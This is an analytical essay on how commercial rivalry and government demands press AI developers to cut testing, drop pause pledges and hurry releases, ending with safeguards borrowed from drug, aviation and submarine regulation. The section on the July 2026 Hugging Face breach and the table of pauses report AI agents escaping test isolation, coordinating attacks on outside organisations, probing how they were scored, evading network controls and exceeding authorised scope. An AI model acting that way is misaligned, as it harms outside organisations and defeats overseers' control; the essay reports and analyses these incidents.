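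The best AI researchers also have far more power than the engineers in Widder's study or at Boeing. Curi reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars and researchers who openly attack company policy. After some of them criticised a pro-AI political group, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give the group another $25 million. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives must put safety first if they want to keep such people. Boeing's certification staff never had this kind of protection, which covers only a small elite and works only while those researchers are scarce.

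People who leave are freer to talk, but they are not typical of those who stay. Some are disappointed, and Landymore notes that a resignation letter can also serve as an advertisement for a new company. That motive hardly applies to Sharma, who said he wanted to study poetry. Staying also affects judgement. Zarkesh writes that he saw the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after he left, and that people who think of themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work does harm. Similarly, someone who has given up a well-paid job has a motive to believe that leaving was right.

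Testimony is easier to judge when it describes something that others can count. Ed Pierson's warning about the Renton factory was also one man's opinion, but he put it in writing while he still worked there, and it concerned things others could see. He counted 38 unfinished aircraft outside the factory in June 2018. By September analysts put the number at about 50, and *The Seattle Times* reported that the backlog of unfinished tasks had grown from about 26,600 to 31,000 in a week, according to the House Transportation Committee. A hurried safety evaluation leaves no such visible evidence, so outsiders have to rely on the word of the people who were there unless the developer publishes how much time its testers requested and received.

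## What AI companies have decided under commercial pressure

Outsiders can check AI companies' release dates, published policies and cancelled launches without relying on what staff say. At first, most of the decisions on record from early 2025 onward favoured speed. From the summer of 2026, several companies also chose to slow down somewhat, usually after something had gone wrong.

### Revenue, a listing and rivals' launches

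In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the money to be made from AI a trap, because a prize worth trillions of dollars a year makes restraint very difficult (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Ten months later Anthropic became the first leading model developer to go public. It raised a record $81.3 billion and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

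OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks. In October, a source told Reuters that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and should hit $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Axios had reported a figure near $70 billion in September. Reuters' sources also said OpenAI was hurrying to sign up investors before Anthropic listed.

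Growth puts less pressure on a company to rush than how quickly its products age and how much it has promised to spend. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which draws on the prospectus. The company has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, about six years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and owes the money however business goes. A company in that position is under constant pressure to release new models, even if no contract sets a deadline.

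Competition shortens the time further. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost and not a strong source. In total, the three companies launched eight models in 11 weeks.

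But Anthropic is not short of money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in hand before the listing and found that the founders' special shares let them largely run the company indefinitely. Shareholders therefore cannot easily vote to speed the company up. Anthropic is better compared with the companies that only just met analysts' profit forecasts, a test it now faces every quarter, than with those whose injury rates rose when they ran out of cash. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised not to "bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). It is too early to tell whether he will keep that promise.

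Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. This is the central assumption of the race models, stated here by a company in the race. But the warning isn't evidence of any particular decision, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### Shorter tests and late reports

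In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI hoped to release the following week. The newspaper linked the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

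A shorter test isn't necessarily worse, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and GPT-4 was a bigger step into the unknown than o3. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Finding them in six days would mean searching about ten times as fast. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time, which supports part of the newspaper's account. I think this is good evidence that OpenAI cut testing time and moderate evidence that competition was the reason, but it doesn't show that o3 was dangerous.

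Several safety reports also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. It had called the first version experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report and told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report six weeks later.

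These cases show that companies put launches ahead of publication, though they don't show that anyone skipped a test. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but for six weeks customers had no evidence of this beyond his statement. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model.

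### Pledges that depend on rivals

Anthropic's safety framework used to contain the best-known promise to stop. In the 2024 version, the company committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

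The company argued that pausing while less careful developers carried on "could result in a world that is less safe", because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

OpenAI had taken a smaller step in the same direction in April 2025. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to confirm first that the danger had changed and to announce any adjustment.

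Both clauses turn the replacement excuse into policy. Each company's precautions now depend partly on what it believes about the others, which is how a race to the bottom starts. Anthropic's honesty has some merit, since a promise that a company would break under pressure protects nobody. But Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant. Amodei wrote in November that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for a pause may seldom be met.

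### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test scored them.

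Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Anthropic's record is not much better. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, in some cases as far back as April, during evaluations it had set up wrongly. Amodei later attributed such incidents partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

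These facts strongly suggest that isolation was weak and detection was slow. They are little evidence of haste, because they don't show that anyone dropped a check to meet a deadline. As with Uber's missing safety department, more time would not necessarily have put the missing controls in place. The breach fits better with a different complaint about speed, that the agents' abilities had grown faster than the methods for supervising them. That could happen even if no planned test was cut short.

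OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra 45 days after tracing the attack. Two days before the rollout, it had classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of hacking risk, the highest in its framework. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking capabilities.

### Pauses, delays and what came before them

The main decisions of 2026 that gave up speed were these:

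| Decision | What came before it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back its Mythos model, February to June | No disclosed incident |
| OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks and holds its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face breach |
| Anthropic halts outside hacking evaluations and pauses riskier training for several weeks, announced 31 August | Its models' breaches of three organisations |
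| Meta delays a Muse model, disclosed by 15 September | No disclosed incident; Meta cited safety and security concerns |
| OpenAI pauses other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, by 25 September | An agent got round network controls on 20 September |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
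| Anthropic moves the start of training its next model from November to January | No specific incident, according to Amodei |

Most of this information comes from the companies themselves, but the account of the GPT-6.1 decision comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed. Accounts of the September pause differ. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

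Three of the seven decisions were direct responses to an incident. The GPT-6.1 decision is closer to how a safety framework is meant to work, because a test found a fault and the company did not ship. It resembles the brake engineer's decision to wait for her nine days of tests, with far more money at stake. But only the Mythos decision clearly preceded the July breach, so the later ones are not independent signs of foresight. Some of these delays might not have happened if the agents had stayed inside their test.

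The breach at least served as a warning, as near misses can when people see them as disasters that almost happened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the breach was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt, but that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults might take over the entire internet.

It is hard to say how much the delays set the companies back. OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that holding back Mythos probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is a serious sacrifice if true, though he was judging his own company's decision.

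Some of the restraint also served the companies' own interests. Few businesses would want to give their passwords to an agent that exceeds its authority. Anthropic wanted the extra weeks partly to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A thief who copied and misused them would harm the public, but the theft would also hurt Anthropic, because the weights are its most valuable property. A delay that protected only people outside the company would be a harder test of a company's priorities.

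The training delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If all progress stopped for six weeks and then resumed at the new rate, the company would still make about 1.8 times as much progress that year as at the old rate. Other work continues when one training run is delayed, so the real reduction is smaller.

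### Must a careful company stay ahead?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives Anthropic's case for competing at all. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers and rivals copy them to keep up. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He argues that the effect is stronger if the company setting the example is in the lead. He also thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

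The 2013 race model partly supports the argument, since a team that knows it has a large lead has room to be more careful. But a lead only helps if the leader uses it for safety, as Anthropic says it did with Mythos. With rivals a few months behind, it doesn't have much time to use. If the lead is three months, the six-week training delay takes up half of it.

Rivals have also recently copied a safety practice. In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. But Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Altman was responding to a public commitment, which a company in second or third place could also have made. He adds that neither company has yet given evaluators everything "employee-like access" implies, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

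Mowshowitz's main objection is that a company that races to set an example gives others a reason to race too. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". They disagree about which effect is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without Anthropic the industry would reach a dangerous level of capability in 36 months with a 20 per cent chance of disaster. With Anthropic it gets there in 30 months, but better practices cut the chance to 15 per cent. Anthropic has then reduced the risk, unless the six lost months of safety research would have cut it by more than five percentage points. Neither side can settle this from the record, because nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic.

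If Amodei rejects a pause only because others would carry on, he should favour one that included everybody, and Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he does. Amodei's other reasons not to pause are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. He says that Anthropic would stop if it lost that belief. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he holds the belief or how he would discover that it was wrong. This seems to me the weakest point in Amodei's case, because a promise to stop means little without a description of the evidence that would trigger it.

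### Proposals to slow down together

By September the heads of both companies were saying they would slow down if others did. On 11 September Bloomberg reported that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). In his first essay, published the next day, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, then common standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, then talks with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders watch but does not slow development. The second would probably need the government's help, since competition law makes some agreements between rivals risky.

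On 30 November Amodei went further than the training delay. Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model for research to make future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, so that people have time to study a model before it helps build its successor. He also asks for mandatory testing and for a ban on training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

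If a company finished such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of this research for about 15 per cent of the time, and a 90-day wait would do so almost until the next model arrived.

OpenAI's proposal depends more on measurement. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower score means a better model. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect, according to *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* in The Straits Times.

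Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out a technical problem with comparing models by their average error per token. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read, and Anthropic's models split each word into more of them than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 900 units, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800. The first has an average error of 0.69 per token and the second 0.50, so the second looks much more advanced. Measuring the error per letter would remove this difference.

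A larger difficulty is that a model can become more dangerous without getting better at predicting text. Mills reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, is one of the techniques behind the recent rapid gains. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to detect what reinforcement learning adds.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI says it wants common rules because it increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Han and colleagues' model of mutual pledges addresses this problem, but it relies on punishing those who break their pledges. The companies' voluntary proposals contain no such penalty, which is an argument for the law that Amodei wants.

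### Those who disagree or doubt the motive

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, citing Meta's own delay as an example of a company acting alone. That position is reasonable if a company's mistakes mostly hurt the company itself, but poor if one careless company can harm everybody. Google's position is less clear. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support for Amodei's September proposal. Google then released its four new models.

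Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects to the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that Amodei has given no thought to controlling the officials who would hold the off switch, and that established companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. The second worry has a long history in other industries. However, Amodei opposes weakening companies' liability for harm and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and neither position obviously benefits a market leader.

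Others suspect that the talk of danger is advertising. Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training run or will see the run begin. The company told investors in October that it had delayed the run by more than a month, then presented the delay as news after the listing. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and two more models came out ten days before the listing.

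Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, but the rise is weak evidence of how they viewed the essay, because the shares joined a major index that day and some funds had to buy them.

The delay may have been real, even though it is fair to suspect marketing. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably occurred, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic may also have wanted both safer models and a reputation for safety. The most useful evidence against pure marketing is that Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview staff, and METR then published the awkward finding that the company was speeding up.

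Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. His September plan lets embedded evaluators publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. They could also settle the question of the delay by reporting when the company first planned to start training, what safety work it did in the extra weeks, and the day training began.

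## Government pressure on AI developers

In February 2026, the Department of War, a customer of Anthropic, gave the company three days to change its policy on how people may use its Claude models. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wanted the military to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow two uses. The dispute went to court, which made public the kind of emails and memos that companies and governments normally keep private. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which is based mainly on facts that neither side disputed.

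### Three days to agree

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The defence department had granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. These bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither see what the department asked Claude to do nor switch the model off.

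In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction. The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

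At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government require companies to fill its orders, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

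Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It rested on a four-page risk assessment by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract, although the department's rules assigned the assessment to its intelligence under secretary. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

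### The government's case

The government's central argument was that a supplier must not decide which lawful operations the military carries out. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the limits, which a commander under attack would not have time to do. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, accepts that a company may turn down military business but objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

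The government also said it could no longer trust Anthropic. Nobody can fully inspect how an AI model reaches its answers, and Michael warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Once it was clear that Anthropic had no access to deployed models, the government argued instead that the company could secretly build its limits into a later version. It pointed out that the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. According to Arab News, the Justice Department added that the restrictions left the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude. It argued that the designation responded to Anthropic's contract terms, not its views, and that judges should defer to the military's predictions about risk.

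The first argument is a good reason for the department to change suppliers, which Lin agreed it could do, but not for making a firm that sells boots to the army stop using Claude for its accounts. The government conceded that no statute authorised that part of Hegseth's order. The argument about trust is weaker, because the department and its cloud providers test each version of Claude before approving it. The government offered no evidence that Anthropic had tampered with a model or planned to.

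Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for public criticism, and that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. She did not order the department to keep using Claude, which it was already replacing. MeriTalk reports that Michael had described the transition as about two-thirds complete in June.

### The second lawsuit

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the second in a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the financial risk to one company against interfering with the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they ruled for the government by two votes to one.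 National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the second law differs from the first and why the majority reached a different result:

| | California, 27 August | Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
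| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused its contract terms |
| Was a hearing needed first? | Yes | No, because the department had to act quickly |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court's majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why". The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at hostile or deceptive conduct, and that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a supply chain risk if it enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked.

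On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Weinger (2026) reported in August that the government was also expected to appeal against Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

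The two courts disagree about why the government acted, and each has some evidence. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract terms, which supports the Washington judges. But newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks, and Michael's assessment lists Anthropic's hostility "through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. The department probably cut ties because of the contract, but anger at the publicity better explains why the punishment went so far beyond it.

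The Washington court's explanation, that the government was responding to the contract terms, is more worrying for other developers because it would mean that refusing was enough to bring on the designation. If the government was instead punishing criticism, a company could protect itself by refusing quietly.

### Safety or control

Hegseth's January order to deploy new models within 30 days of release is better evidence of pressure for speed than this dispute, which has little to do with haste. Nobody asked Anthropic to skip a test or release a model early, and the three-day deadline came after months of negotiation.

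Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is about safety. Amodei claimed that Claude was not reliable enough, and testers could check this by counting how often it picks the wrong target in simulations. If it made fewer mistakes than trained soldiers, the objection would be much weaker. Hegseth answered that other suppliers had no such concerns, but that does not show whether Claude, or any rival model, is ready.

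The objection to mass surveillance is mostly about who decides whether to allow it. Making a model more reliable would not answer that objection, because a model that never made a mistake would be better at watching a whole population. An elected legislature has a better claim than a company to make that decision. Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can do, which is a reason for Congress to act but a weaker reason for a supplier to decide in its place.

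The Washington ruling could affect safety more directly, because the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating it. Developers use similar training to stop models from helping make a pathogen. National Law Review warns that the same reading could cover ordinary commercial features, such as software updates or cutting off customers who do not pay. The department may never use the law this way, but a developer that wants military work now has a reason to train its models to refuse less.

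The size of the penalty matters too. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions" in revenue in 2026, at least 20 times as much. The Washington majority doubted that the label had done much harm, since the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion. But Lin's injunction had suspended the widest measures since March, so the valuation is poor evidence of the harm they would have caused. Anthropic could also afford to refuse because most of its revenue came from elsewhere. A smaller supplier might give in, as the shuttle contractor Morton Thiokol did when it withdrew its objection to the Challenger launch after NASA, a major customer, disputed it.

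### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. According to OpenAI, the contract allows "all lawful purposes" but rules out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. Outsiders would need to see the full contract to tell whether these limits forbid anything the law allows. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon was also installing Google's Gemini on classified networks.

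Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the military of a capable model, so the excuse that another company would replace it would have been accurate in this case. The refusal may have made it harder for rivals to accept the same terms without explanation, since OpenAI felt it had to describe its limits in public. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Clearinghouse's record of the case.

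### China as a reason for speed

American officials often argue that caution about AI would help China win. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In September 2026, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and CBS News quoted him as saying the country would not be "putting on brakes".

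Companies use the same argument when they want something from the government. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on material that copyright law denied to American ones. Both sides used a version of this argument in the Anthropic case. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former officials argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank cited the company's own warnings about dangerous AI as a reason to side with the Pentagon.

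Whether competition with China justifies dropping a safety measure depends on the size of the lead and the time the measure takes, as it does when companies compete. Officials seldom give either figure, and earlier American governments overestimated both Germany's atomic bomb programme and the Soviet missile force. These speeches make it easier for a manager to justify dropping a test, but they are not evidence that a developer has dropped one because of what an official said.

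China's government also wants speed, particularly in the adoption of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The government's other demands can slow developers down. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, and the rules cover political content as well as safety. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that technical problems then delayed the model. In July 2026 the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some humanlike AI agents as new rules approached.

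In these examples, the Chinese government presses for adoption, self-reliance and political control at the same time. They do not establish whether any Chinese developer has cut safety work to please officials. That is harder to find out than in the United States, because a Chinese company is unlikely to sue its country's military and make such a dispute public.

### Governments that ask for caution

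On 25 September, the day the Washington court ruled against Anthropic, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcement followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, and Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Neither government promised to slow AI development. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model, rivals who learn that they are closely matched may become more reckless. Sharing news of accidents should be less risky than sharing news of progress, because it can reveal a danger without revealing who is ahead.

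Four days later Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and *Forbes*, it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force and, like the companies' own proposals to slow down, sets no penalty for violations. It could still help an engineer who wants more time, if she can take her concern to an auditor instead of a manager who is trying to meet a launch date.

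Laws put more pressure on AI developers than requests do. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's Senate Bill 53. The European Union has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. But an EU law that took effect in July 2026 postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*.

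## Safeguards that have held under pressure, and whether AI has them

The White House accord sets no penalty for breaking it, and a frontier developer can rewrite its own safety framework. Older industries also rely on safeguards that a manager in a hurry cannot easily remove, because a regulator, a court or an independent engineer controls them.

### Approval before sale

In 1937 the American drug maker S.E. Massengill checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped it across the country. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and a 1962 law made the requirement stricter. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar approval system for AI.

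If a regulator must approve a brake before it is sold, the firm can no longer ship on Friday and test next month. It has to wait for the nine days of test results. The regulator needs a written requirement (such as a response within one second at −30°C), a test that reliably shows whether a brake meets it, and the power to refuse approval.

The European Union long accepted some high-risk medical devices on less clinical evidence than the FDA required. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, found that devices approved first in the EU had 2.9 times the rate of later safety alerts and recalls (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 6.2). Companies may have taken their more experimental devices to Europe first, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

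A US study seems to show the opposite. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) examined 28,556 devices and found that those with full FDA approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of those that had taken a lighter route. But the FDA reserves full approval mainly for the riskiest devices, which would probably fail more often under any system.

Approval also weakens when the regulator delegates the checking to the company. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 to fix this system. The FAA must now approve each new company employee who does certification work on its behalf, and it can fine companies whose managers interfere with these employees. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating work on critical features. Boeing employees who do this work for the FAA reported less interference in 2022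 than in 2019, though Boeing had other reasons to change after two crashes.

The law barred the FAA from approving airliners without modern crew alerts after December 2022. Two versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline, so Congress soon gave way and exempted them, on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

No American law requires a frontier developer to get permission before it releases a model. China comes closer by requiring security assessments of public chatbots. *Certified Safe* describes a scheme modelled on the FAA's approval of aircraft. A developer would need authorisation before starting a very large training run. During training, it would agree with the regulator on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one, and it could release the model only after passing.

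Starting before training makes sense because a model can do damage before anyone buys it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Writing the list would be harder, in part because there is no agreed measure of, for example, how likely an agent is to exceed its authority. The agents were also apparently trying to find out how the test scored them, a problem that drug trials do not have.

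An audit is a weaker substitute, because an auditor reports on a company but doesn't decide whether it may sell its product. California's legislators removed an audit requirement from Senate Bill 53 before passing it. Illinois has an audit law for frontier developers, but it is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

How well audits work as a safeguard will depend a lot on who pays the auditors. In Europe, manufacturers hire private firms to certify their medical devices. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes one reply that treated clinical data as commercially sensitive because the certifier was working for the manufacturer. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reports that researchers who asked about 192 devices withdrawn or recalled in Britain got clinical data from only four manufacturers.

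### Authority to stop work

Before Challenger, Lawrence Mulloy could waive a launch constraint on his own project, and did so six times. After Columbia, the accident board recommended that an independent authority control NASA's technical requirements and every waiver of them. The authority was to have its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set one up under its chief engineer, then reorganised it so that much of the authority ran through field centre directors, separately from programme managers.

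In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely. Unlike the Challenger engineers, the objectors reached the top official, but they lacked the authority to stop the launch because the decision was Griffin's, and he was also responsible for the schedule.

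NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew. If safety had not improved from the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would still have been about two in three.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme has a stronger record. The Navy created it after the *Thresher* sank in 1963, to certify that a submarine can keep water out and surface if it floods. Programme managers may choose only among options that a separate technical authority has accepted. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and has lost only the *Scorpion* since. The Navy had never certified the *Scorpion* under SUBSAFE, although Kroll and colleagues count it as covered by the programme. Better submarine design probably explains part of the improvement.

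Kroll and colleagues describe a milder version at some software companies. Engineers set an "error budget" for how much a service may fail. A budget of 0.1 per cent downtime allows about 43 minutes a month, and once failures have used that up, the team delays new features. Executives can override the limit, but must explain why afterwards. They agree to the limit before they know which launch it will delay, which makes it harder to dispute later. But an outage costs the company money, while much of the harm an AI model could do to outsiders would not.

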